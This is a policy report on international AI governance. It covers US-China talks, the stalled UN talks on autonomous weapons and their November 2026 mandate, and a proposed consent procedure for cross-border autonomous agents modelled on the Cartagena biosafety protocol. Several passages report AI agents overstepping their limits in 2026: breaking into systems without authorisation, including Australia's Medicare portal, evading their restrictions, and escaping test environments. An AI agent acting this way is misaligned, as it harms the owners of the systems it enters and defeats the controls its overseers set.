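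In practice, the talks on AI risk and the competition over technology affect each other. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A Chinese official who shares this view has little reason to describe how China's military supervises its AI systems, since the information might help an opponent stay ahead. Brookings lists the link to export controls among the issues the two governments need to settle for the talks to go well.

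American models carried out the unauthorised intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed in 2026, but Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. His statement makes it harder for the two countries to use an incident channel honestly, because the US government would have to expect some warnings about American companies.

For now, the September commitments deserve more weight than the Shenzhen talks because each government endorsed them and can hold the other to the wording. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is not clear whether officials also held the round of the dialogue promised for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the military understanding is real, they could put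 it in a joint text there without either making a new concession.

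## Why have the UN talks on autonomous weapons stalled?

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have stalled mainly because several military powers do not want binding limits, and because the forum lets any one of them block a decision. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss these weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. About 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. On 21 November 2026, the conference settled for two more years of work on a document that may not be binding.

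### A forum where every country has a veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention is a framework, and its restrictions are in protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews explains. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, reports that the forum has adopted no new law to regulate weapons in 30 years. The parties did add a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing explosives left over from wars.

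The forum's defenders value it because the main military powers take part. India and South Korea both made this point at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The main military powers might well leave a forum that could outvote them.

The parties began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, and gave it ten days of meetings for the following year. Like the conference, the group works by consensus, so a government can block a text in the group or later at the conference.

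In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. They affirm that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They do not specify which weapons an army must give up. The August session that year ran until 3:08 a.m., and *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019) called the session's report disappointing.

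By the 2021 review conference, 40 countries wanted new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The conference gave the experts ten more days to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. In 2023 the parties set the more definite task of formulating the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

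The group met formally for 30 days over three years on that task, and adopted the elements in September 2026. The elements characterise an autonomous weapon, affirm that humanitarian law applies, require "control and human judgment", and list measures on risk and accountability. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this a "monumental result". Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental.

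Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethics, or whether a weapon is predictable and explainable. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, the two countries also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

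### What would count as human control?

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Somebody who presses a button without knowing what the weapon will hit has some control, but not enough to make a responsible decision. The word "meaningful" rules out such token involvement, but it does not specify how much a person must know or how late they must be able to call off an attack.

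The United States instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon required in a 2012 policy. Gizmodo's *First-Ever International Killer Robots Summit Was a Human Rights Flop* reports that the US government repeated the phrase in a February 2023 declaration on military AI. A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon and then leave it alone, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still affect what it does. "Appropriate" also gives each army more freedom to decide how much judgment is needed.

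Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol 20 square kilometres for six hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. The commander may have exercised appropriate judgement in choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Meaningful human control also depends on facts such as whether civilians might drive into the area and whether anyone can recall the drone if they do.

Negotiators have tried to combine human judgment and human control in one phrase. In 2025 they debated "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Italy said that under the elements agreed in 2026, people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Each government can therefore endorse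 the wording without changing its own practice.

The definition of the weapon matters just as much. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Software that recommends targets to an officer, who then approves each strike, does not meet that description. Yet Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. The deleted check on AI-identified targets might have brought some of these strikes under the rules.

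### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Most treaty proposals have two tiers. States would prohibit the autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable and set conditions for using the others. Cordula Droege of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

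The main disagreement is over which weapons the first tier should prohibit. The Red Cross would prohibit unpredictable weapons and any that target people directly. In its working paper for the experts' last session, described in ICRC (2026), it also proposed restricting the remaining weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks but not a civilian house that soldiers had occupied. A narrower first tier would prohibit only weapons that nobody could use legally under existing law.

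| System | Red Cross proposal | Narrower prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles | Allowed, with limits | Allowed |
| A drone that hunts tanks in a set area | Allowed, with limits | Allowed |
| A drone that hunts individual soldiers | Prohibited | Disputed, since it must recognise civilians and soldiers who surrender |
| A weapon whose effects its user cannot predict | Prohibited | Probably prohibited |
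| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |

The two versions differ most over weapons that target people. The narrower rule could let an army keep such a weapon if it trusts the software to recognise a surrendering soldier, while the Red Cross's rule would ban the weapon however good its software was.

### The conference of November 2026

Before the parties met on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty, which they wanted to finish within a year. The United States proposed a five-year timetable.

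Russia objected on the first day to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. It accused the EU of politicising the talks, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. Delegates had to move into informal sessions and lost time because of the dispute. On the final day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president to protest the exclusion of countries that had not joined the convention.

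About 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Other counts vary because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke for a treaty at the conference.

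It is also hard to count the states that oppose a binding agreement. Antena 3, citing the Guardian, reports that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred an agreement without legal force. But France had told the preparatory meeting that it could support negotiations on a future instrument, and HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes a French attempt in November to combine binding and non-binding rules. China was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, a position that carried little risk for it while Russia and the United States were certain to refuse.

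The American delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it did not offer to put the idea into a treaty.

Delegates spent hours on a few words and finished after four on Saturday morning. Some would not accept "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker verb, which English-language reports give as "develop" or "elaborate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* attributes this account to the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to open formal negotiations, which goes further than the wording they accepted.

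Under the mandate, the experts will work by consensus in 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The focus on applying existing law suits governments that consider that law sufficient, because the instrument need not add new prohibitions.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but Nakamitsu noted that the parties now at least had two years to produce an instrument, and that it could still become binding, according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and said concern had grown during 2026 as AI systems showed they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. Stop Killer Robots called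 the mandate "watered-down" and warned that delay puts civilians at risk.

The mandate is an advance, as Nakamitsu says. The parties asked for possible measures in 2021, elements of an instrument in 2023, and the instrument itself in 2026. But the critics are right that no opponent of a binding treaty has made any concessions. Any of them can block the text in 2028, or accept it only as a voluntary code.

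### What the opponents argue

Russia's main argument is that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Under that law, an army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before it attacks. These duties still apply when a machine selects the target. If a commander cannot predict what a weapon will hit, using it near civilians may already be illegal.

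That is a serious argument, but existing law does not specify how long an officer may leave a weapon to search unattended, or whether the weapon may target a person based on a heat signature. Austria worries that countries will answer these questions differently. States have also added specific rules to general ones before. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, although humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

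Russia also told the September meeting that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. A machine does not panic or seek revenge, and it might hit a target more precisely than a frightened soldier. If so, a ban could lead to more deaths. The claim is plausible for some weapons, such as a gun that shoots down missiles. It is much harder to check for drones that attack people, because public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in an attack.

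India wants rules that keep up with the technology without stigmatising it or impeding legitimate research and peaceful uses. Software that lets a drone follow a tank could also help it follow a lost hiker, so a rule on components would affect far more than weapons. India also asked other governments to recognise that countries face different security conditions, and favoured more deliberation, including on how states apply the agreed elements at home.

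The United States said that experts still had to clarify how humanitarian law applies and when an army must repeat its legal review of a weapon after modifying it. A software update, for example, may change how a weapon behaves within months of its review. The United States suggested more meetings each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Some of this would be useful in any treaty talks, but five years is a long time, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can agree treaties in 15 months.

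The talks have stalled in large part because autonomous weapons offer a military advantage, though governments seldom say so bluntly. A drone that doesn't need its operator's approval, for example, can still attack when jamming cuts the link between them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* says that Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons.

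### Which cause matters most?

Russia's tactics in November kept the conference from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately, while the United States had sought a text that everyone could accept. But the United States would not accept a binding commitment either, so the conference would probably have produced much the same mandate without the obstruction.

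Disagreement over definitions held the talks back for years but matters less now. In September the American delegate said that a characterisation of autonomous weapons had "long eluded us", and welcomed the one the group had found. The remaining vagueness about human control probably has more to do with states' interests than with difficulty over wording, since a precise standard would show which weapons fail it.

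The consensus rule allows a few countries to block treaty negotiations that about 100 support, but it does not explain why they want to. Majority voting might have allowed negotiations to begin, but Russia and the United States could still have refused to sign the resulting treaty. The rule therefore has more effect on whether a treaty exists than on whether it binds the leading military powers.

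The two remaining explanations, the objection to new law and the wish for military advantage, are difficult to separate. If existing law already prohibited everything a treaty would, the treaty's opponents would lose little by signing it. Their resistance suggests that they expect it to rule out something they may want. They could also fear that vague new wording would expose lawful weapons to political attack. Either way, the main obstacle is that these governments do not want to be bound, and a better definition or a stricter timetable would not change that.

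### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution there. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against, and China and Israel abstained, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia complained that the text undermined the work in Geneva. In December 2024 the full Assembly adopted another resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

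In October 2026, a month before the conference, 163 states supported a First Committee resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, far more than the 100 or so that backed binding rules in Geneva. The General Assembly has more members than the convention, but supporting the resolution also required less commitment, because a government can vote for talks in New York without accepting a treaty or a deadline.

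The nuclear powers have been cautious in Assembly votes on related subjects. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The vote suggests that a shared principle becomes much harder to accept once it is in a UN text that covers whole military systems. It does not prove that Washington had abandoned the principle Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, because the resolution covered much more than the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American government had changed since then.

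### The route outside the convention

Campaigners have bypassed the forum twice before. In 1996 the convention's parties agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban on antipersonnel mines in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. That effort began in February 2007, and governments agreed on a treaty in May 2008.

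The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Members of the landmine ban still destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. A country that clears mines from its own fields benefits whatever Russia does. A ban can also make a weapon harder to buy and more embarrassing to use.

Recent events show the limits of this protection. The United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and neither country had joined the treaty banning them. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine ban. They had followed it for years even though Russia had not joined, but decided to leave when the threat of a Russian attack seemed more serious.

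Autonomous weapons would put more strain on such a treaty. Members could still restrict exports of weapons that target people and refuse to buy them, and their allies might find joint operations with them awkward. But a member facing an army with faster autonomous weapons would have a strong reason to leave, and its soldiers' safety would depend on the actions of countries that had never joined.

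Moving the talks out of the convention might also lose some of the treaty's supporters. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate but cautioned against such a move because rival processes could deepen divisions. However, a credible threat to leave might make opponents more flexible in Geneva, since a treaty written without them would contain none of their amendments. Stop Killer Robots has suggested starting negotiations in the General Assembly if talks under the convention fail.

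### What carries over to frontier AI?

The two-tier approach could suit frontier AI. Governments could prohibit giving AI systems autonomy for a few activities, such as unsupervised AI research on successor systems, and set conditions for others. They could also agree on the substance first and decide its legal force later, as the experts did. Deferring legal force helped rivals produce a common text, but it also let them postpone the hardest question, which was whether the text would be binding.

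Autonomous weapons are easier to define than general-purpose AI agents. A weapon is built to use force, so negotiators can write rules about who chooses the target and who can stop the attack. A general-purpose agent's work has no single act equivalent to the attack. In one night it might read files, install software, send messages and delete a database, and whether any of these is dangerous depends on the context. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was researching public spending on medicine at the time. A rule requiring human approval for the decisive act would need a way to identify that act among thousands of ordinary ones.

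The Geneva text would also apply too late. It no longer refers to design and development, but frontier developers' agents caused the 2026 incidents during testing. The last chance to prevent harm may come when someone connects an agent to the open internet or removes a safeguard, because nobody can foresee each step the agent will take afterward.

Existing law is also less settled for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. Even governments that reject a new weapons treaty accept that humanitarian law binds them in war, but states disagree about whether they must stop an AI agent from entering a foreign server in peacetime. The claim that existing law is enough is therefore a much weaker argument against new rules for frontier AI.

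A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would face a harder version of the problem faced by the landmine treaty, which neither country joined. Most countries could achieve something by themselves by destroying mines or clearing fields, but most have no frontier AI laboratory to restrain. They do have some power over which foreign AI systems companies may sell or use on their territory.

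## Could countries consent to autonomous AI as they do to modified organisms?

Countries already control the entry of genetically modified organisms, which, like autonomous AI, can spread and do harm once they cross a border. Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, a country must be notified before anyone first ships it a modified seed, tree or fish for release into the environment, and it can refuse. This procedure is called advance informed agreement.

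A similar rule for AI would let each country decide which autonomous agents companies may offer on its territory, without giving it a veto over what other countries accept. The rule could work for a product that its developer sells abroad and can switch off, but it would do much less about an agent that runs in one country and breaks into a server in another, as happened in 2026.

### Why importing countries wanted a say

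A living modified organism is a plant, animal or microbe with a new combination of genetic material made through modern biotechnology. Maize seed with an added gene for making insecticide is one example, but oil pressed from that maize is not, because it contains nothing living.

In *Biosafety*, Tsioumani (2021) traces the dispute to the mid-1990s, when companies began selling cotton that produces insecticide and soybeans that tolerate weedkiller. Sceptics feared that the new genes would pass to wild plants or harm useful insects, and that nobody could reverse a release that went wrong. Developing countries also saw that companies were designing crops mainly for farms and markets in rich countries. These developing countries had already pressed successfully for biosafety rules in the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, and those rules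 led to the protocol.

The main exporters of modified crops, negotiating as the "Miami Group", wanted free trade in them and worried that governments would cite precaution to protect their own farmers. Most developing countries and the European Union, where mad cow disease still alarmed the public, wanted the rules to cover all modified products. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, broke down in February 1999. Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal eleven months later, and it took effect in 2003.

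A food crisis in southern Africa showed why importing countries worried about genetically modified crops. In late 2002, shortages threatened up to 13 million people in seven countries, and about three-quarters of the maize donated by the United States could have been genetically modified. The grain was whole, so farmers could have planted it. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe agreed to take it if it was milled first so that it couldn't grow. Lesotho and Swaziland accepted it whole. Zambia refused it, partly to protect its farm exports to Europe.

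The protocol was not yet in force, so these governments were using a power they already had. The protocol added a right to information in advance and an agreed way of reaching a decision.

### How advance informed agreement works

The procedure applies before the first intentional shipment of a living modified organism for release into the importing country's environment, for instance as seed. The exporting country must notify the importing country's authority in writing or make the exporter do so. The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires the notice to describe the genetic change and the intended use, and to include a risk assessment and advice on safe handling. The notice must also disclose whether the exporting country has banned the organism and, if so, why. The exporting country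 must legally require the exporter to provide accurate information.

The importing country then has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and indicate whether it looks complete. Within the same period, it must tell the exporter whether the shipment has to wait for written consent or can go ahead without it after at least 90 days.

If the country requires written consent, it has 270 days from receiving the notice to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline by a stated period. The days it spends waiting for information do not count, so a decision can take much longer than 270 days. The country must give reasons unless it approves the import unconditionally.

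A missed deadline does not count as consent. This protects a country with only a few overworked officials, but it can also leave an exporter waiting indefinitely for an answer.

The importing country must have the risk assessed before it decides. It can require the exporter to do the assessment and whoever sent the notice to pay for it. Assessors identify new traits that might cause harm, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, and advise whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. They compare the organism with its unmodified parent in the place where it would live. The same modified maize could therefore pose a greater risk in Mexico, where maize has wild relatives, than in a country without them.

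The protocol's version of precaution lets a country refuse an organism even when scientists cannot yet establish how much harm it would do. The annex on risk assessment adds that a lack of knowledge should not necessarily be taken as a sign of either danger or safety.

The importing country can change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information, but must then inform past notifiers within 30 days and explain why. An exporter with new evidence can ask for a review, and the country must reply with reasons within 90 days.

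### Exemptions, accidents and liability

The procedure does not apply to organisms passing through a country or to those destined for "contained use", such as work in a sealed laboratory, that meets the importing country's standards. The entire protocol excludes shipments of human medicines covered by other international agreements or organisations. The parties can also jointly exempt organisms they consider unlikely to do harm, and a single country can waive the procedure for its own imports.

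Crops intended for food, animal feed or processing come under a lighter rule. A country that approves such a crop for its own market must inform the others within 15 days through the Biosafety Clearing-House, a shared information system that holds national laws, decisions and summaries of risk assessments. Importing countries, which are told only after that approval, then decide under their own laws whether to import it. The rule does not cover field trials.

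The protocol also covers accidents. Once a government knows of a release that may spread into another country and is likely to do significant harm there, it must notify that country and consult it immediately. Each party must list a contact point for these warnings and take steps to prevent unintended spread, such as requiring a risk assessment before an organism's first release.

Negotiators could not agree on who should pay for damage, so they left the question to later talks. Those talks produced the Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress in 2010. It requires parties to provide for response measures when a modified organism damages biodiversity, but leaves most of the detail to national law. Tsioumani finds it difficult to predict which cases those laws will cover.

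### How the protocol has worked

The full procedure covers less trade than its place in the treaty suggests, because it applies only to the first shipment of an organism for release. Later shipments of the same seed are exempt from it, as are soybeans shipped for animal feed. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by staff of the chemical company BASF, reports that regulators have applied procedures of this kind mostly to farm crops.

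The protocol has over 170 parties, but the United States cannot join because it has never joined the parent convention. Canada and Argentina, which also export modified crops, have not joined either. Members can still apply their own import laws to American seed, but the protocol does not require the American government to notify them, and they can only encourage it to contribute information to the clearing-house. The same weakness would be more serious in an AI version without the United States, since most frontier developers are American.

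In 2003 these three exporters challenged the European Union at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU had approved no biotech products between 1998 and 2003, because a blocking minority of member states opposed every approval until the EU finished its rules on labelling and tracing. The EU cited the protocol and the precautionary principle in its defence. The WTO panel found that the EU's "undue delay" had broken trade rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. A country's right to withhold consent under one treaty might therefore not protect it from claims under another. An AI review could face a similar challenge, probably under the rules on trade in services, if a government used it to shelter its own AI companies.

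Countries differ in how well they can assess risk. In a 2022 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the protocol's parties noted that almost all of them had permanent biosafety staff. Kenya, for example, has a National Biosafety Authority, whose chairman told the October 2026 biodiversity conference that Africa must help shape global decisions (KBC's *NBA reaffirms commitment to biosafety, environmental protection* (2026)).

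A country may have staff and still be unable to judge a new kind of organism. The parties' general guidance on risk assessment took more than ten years of expert meetings, consultation and testing, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. Third World Network, a campaign group, reported that developing countries in particular supported the guidance when governments tested it. Developing countries are still asking for help, and in August 2026 the African Group, Peru, Indonesia and others called for dedicated funding to build skills in synthetic biology, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026).

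Tsioumani credits the protocol with helping many countries, especially developing ones, write their own biotechnology rules. The BASF review criticizes governments for focusing almost entirely on precaution and neglecting the benefits of biotechnology. BASF has an obvious interest in easier approvals, but the criticism has some merit, because regulators may be blamed for visible damage from a harmful seed they approved, while few people notice the harvests lost when they reject a useful one.

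The treaty is still slowly developing. At the October 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, the parties adopted eight decisions under the protocol in one day, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). The conference also produced decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms (CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026). Governments will next meet in Ecuador in 2028 (Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*).

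### An AI version, clause by clause

The protocol does not cover software, so applying it to AI is only an analogy. Suppose an American company wants to offer Kenyan businesses an agent that can work for two days without human approval, using their passwords. An AI version of the protocol might handle the request like this.

| Clause | Modified organisms | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First shipment for release | First offer in a country of an agent above an agreed level of autonomy |
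| Notice | Genetic change, intended use and risk assessment | Tools, network access, length of unattended runs, test results and past incidents |
| Decision | Within 270 days, with silence not counting as consent | Within about 30 days, with the same rule on silence |
| Risk assessment | Importing country ensures it happens and may charge the notifier | Countries share one assessment of the agent, add local checks and charge the developer |
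| Review | Country may change its decision on new evidence | Country may also withdraw consent after an incident |
| Exemptions | Contained use, transit and many medicines | Sealed tests and data merely passing through a country's networks |
| Lighter rule | Notice within 15 days of approving a food or feed crop | Notice within 15 days of releasing an agent that can only read and draft |
| Clearing-house | Laws, decisions and risk summaries | The same, plus a record of incidents |
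| Unintended spread | Warn and consult affected countries | Warn them of any unauthorised access |
| Liability | Response measures under national law | Stop the agent, preserve its records and pay for repairs |

The trigger should depend on the agent's permissions as well as on the model behind it. Kenya could then accept the agent on condition that a person approves every payment and deletion. This resembles the demand in 2002 for milled maize, which can't be planted but still feeds people. An agent that needs approval for these actions can likewise still do most of its work. Published model weights are more like whole grain, because anyone who has them could remove the approval requirement.

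The exemption for contained use is harder to apply to AI. Developers would want it for testing, and most of the known escapes in 2026 happened during tests. The protocol's definition requires measures that "effectively limit" an organism's contact with the outside world, so a leaky test environment would not qualify. But the leak might go unnoticed until an agent had used it. An AI version could require an independent check of the test environment before the exemption applies. Domestic tests would stay outside the consent procedure.

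The duty to warn of unintended spread would have been more useful to Australia than a right of refusal. Under the protocol, that duty begins when a government knows of the release. In the Medicare case, the company knew first, so an AI version would need to require developers to report to their own government at once, with a threshold low enough to cover breaches like that one. If there had been a listed contact point, the warning would at least not have gone to a public tip-off mailbox.

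The confidentiality rules for modified organisms would need little change to cover AI. An exporter may ask to keep commercial information confidential, but not a general description of the organism, a summary of its risk assessment or the emergency plans. An AI developer would likewise have to disclose what its agent can do and how to stop it.

Governments would also have to decide which reasons for refusal to allow. The protocol lets importing countries consider social and economic effects that arise from damage to biodiversity, as long as they respect their other international obligations. If Kenya could refuse an agent because it threatened call-centre jobs, many governments would use the procedure to protect industries for reasons unrelated to safety. Disallowing that reason would exclude what may be Kenyan voters' main concern about AI. A treaty on cross-border harm would be better without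 job losses as a ground for refusal, since each country can already regulate its own labour market.

### Who would assess the agents?

Much of an agent's risk is the same in every country. If it tends to ignore restrictions when it gets stuck, one group of testers can establish that for everyone. The rest of the risk depends on where the agent works. An agent that causes no problems on well-maintained servers might break into an ageing government portal like Australia's. Countries could therefore share the expensive tests and each examine their own weak points, much as biosafety assessors consider both a modified plant and the place where it would grow.

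Shared testing could prevent a great deal of duplicate work, but governments may accept the same test results and still disagree about how much risk to take. In the WTO case, the United States and its allies also complained that six EU member states had banned biotech products that the EU had approved.

The assessors would also need to be independent. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Conflict of interest policy and caution on gene drives* (2018) reports that a public relations firm, using $1.6 million from the Gates Foundation, recruited at least 65 people to join a UN online forum on synthetic biology. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, considers this an attempt to skew the outcome. The parties to the biodiversity treaties adopted conflict-of-interest rules that year, but kept experts' declarations of interest confidential.

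Many of the people best able to test a frontier AI agent work for a developer or depend on one for access. Excluding them all would leave the assessors short of expertise. Publishing their interests and having someone without such ties sign the final assessment would preserve much more of that expertise.

### A 270-day review of a seven-week leader

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, has found that a leading model stays at the top for a median of about 49 days. At that pace, five or six models would lead in turn during a 270-day review. Kenya might approve an agent that its developer was about to withdraw.

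The volume of work would be as much of a problem as the delay. A new leading model every seven weeks means about seven a year. If 170 countries each reviewed every one, together they would have to make about 1,200 decisions a year on the leading models alone.

Consent could instead cover a set of permissions, so that a developer could put a newer model behind the same agent without seeking consent again. This would mean fewer reviews, but a more capable model may find ways around restrictions that worked on its predecessor. One compromise would be to follow the protocol, which lets an importing country accept some shipments at the same time as it is notified of them. Developers could similarly give notice of routine updates as they release them. They would need new consent only to give an agent more autonomy, or when agreed tests showed a large increase in dangerous capabilities.

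An AI regulator can also reasonably decide faster than a biosafety regulator, because a developer can cut off a hosted agent within hours if a country withdraws its consent, while a seed's descendants are hard to collect from the countryside. This makes it more reasonable to approve an agent after 30 days and monitor its behavior. Thirty days would still be more than half the time a typical leading model stays on top. Meanwhile, Kenyan businesses could keep using the version they already had, with its more limited autonomy. Security fixes should be exempt from the wait, since delaying them could cause the harm the review is meant to prevent.

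The rules would need updating too. At the same median pace, about 15 models would take the lead in the two years between the conferences in Yerevan and Ecuador. A treaty could set a fixed procedure and let a standing technical body revise the tests and the level of autonomy that triggers a review. This would give the body considerable power, so governments that distrust international regulators might insist on a right to reject its changes.

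### Agents that reach a country that refused them

Modified seed is shipped with documents, and customs officers can stop it at a port, but an agent hosted abroad arrives over an ordinary internet connection. The most practical checkpoint is the developer's account system, which can check a customer's billing address and location. That is easier than checking nationality, which Anthropic found it could not do in June 2026. But customers can disguise their location, and the refusing country would depend on a foreign company to enforce its decision.

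People don't even need an account to run a model whose weights have been published. A government could forbid local companies to use the model, and large companies would probably comply. But it could not expect compliance from criminals, or from people in other countries who aimed the model at its networks.

A harder problem arises even when everyone obeys the rules. Suppose Kenya refuses an agent and Germany accepts it. A German company then tells the agent to order parts, and the agent logs into a Kenyan supplier's website.

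If using a Kenyan website counts as entering Kenya, any agent with open internet access would need consent from every country whose websites it might use. Suppose that each of 170 countries has a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all agree is 0.99^170, or about 18%. Real governments influence one another, so the true figure would differ, but a few refusals could still block the agent almost everywhere, even in countries that had agreed to it.

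If a login from Germany does not count as entering Kenya, Kenya's refusal keeps the agent away from Kenyan customers but not from Kenyan servers. Countries could narrow this gap by requiring developers to stop their agents from logging into systems in a country that has refused them, while still letting them read public pages. The rule would be hard to apply because a Kenyan company may keep its data on a server in Ireland. It would also fail against an agent that evades its restrictions, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare case.

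Refusal would still have some value. A business that gives an agent its passwords grants access that an outside agent would have to break in to get. Kenya could limit the damage from such agents' mistakes by keeping them out of its hospitals and banks. It would remain exposed to agents elsewhere, and would have to rely on the developer state's uncertain duty to prevent harm from them.

### The comparison with gene drives

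Biologists already face a similar problem with gene drives. An animal normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. Scientists can engineer a gene drive that nearly all offspring inherit, and they hope to use gene drives to reduce or alter populations of mosquitoes that carry malaria.

A simplified calculation shows how fast a drive could spread. Suppose the drive is harmless, starts in 1% of the gene copies in a large, well-mixed population, and is passed to all the offspring of any animal with at least one copy. An offspring then lacks the drive only if it gets an ordinary copy from both parents, so the share of ordinary copies is squared each generation. It falls from 0.99 to about 0.98 in the first generation and to about 0.08 after eight, when the drive makes up about 92% of gene copies. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at around 1%. If a generation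 took a month, the drive would reach that 92% share in less time than the protocol gives one country to decide on an import. Real populations are less well mixed, and some animals would probably develop resistance.

A country that develops and releases such mosquitoes at home exports nothing, so the consent procedure might never begin, even though the mosquitoes could fly into a neighbouring country that had refused them. The neighbour could argue that a government that expects mosquitoes to cross the border is moving them intentionally and needs consent. The releasing government would reply that it intended only a release at home. If that reading held, it would have to prevent the spread where it could, warn its neighbours and consult them. The protocol's text does not settle the argument because it does not define "intentional".

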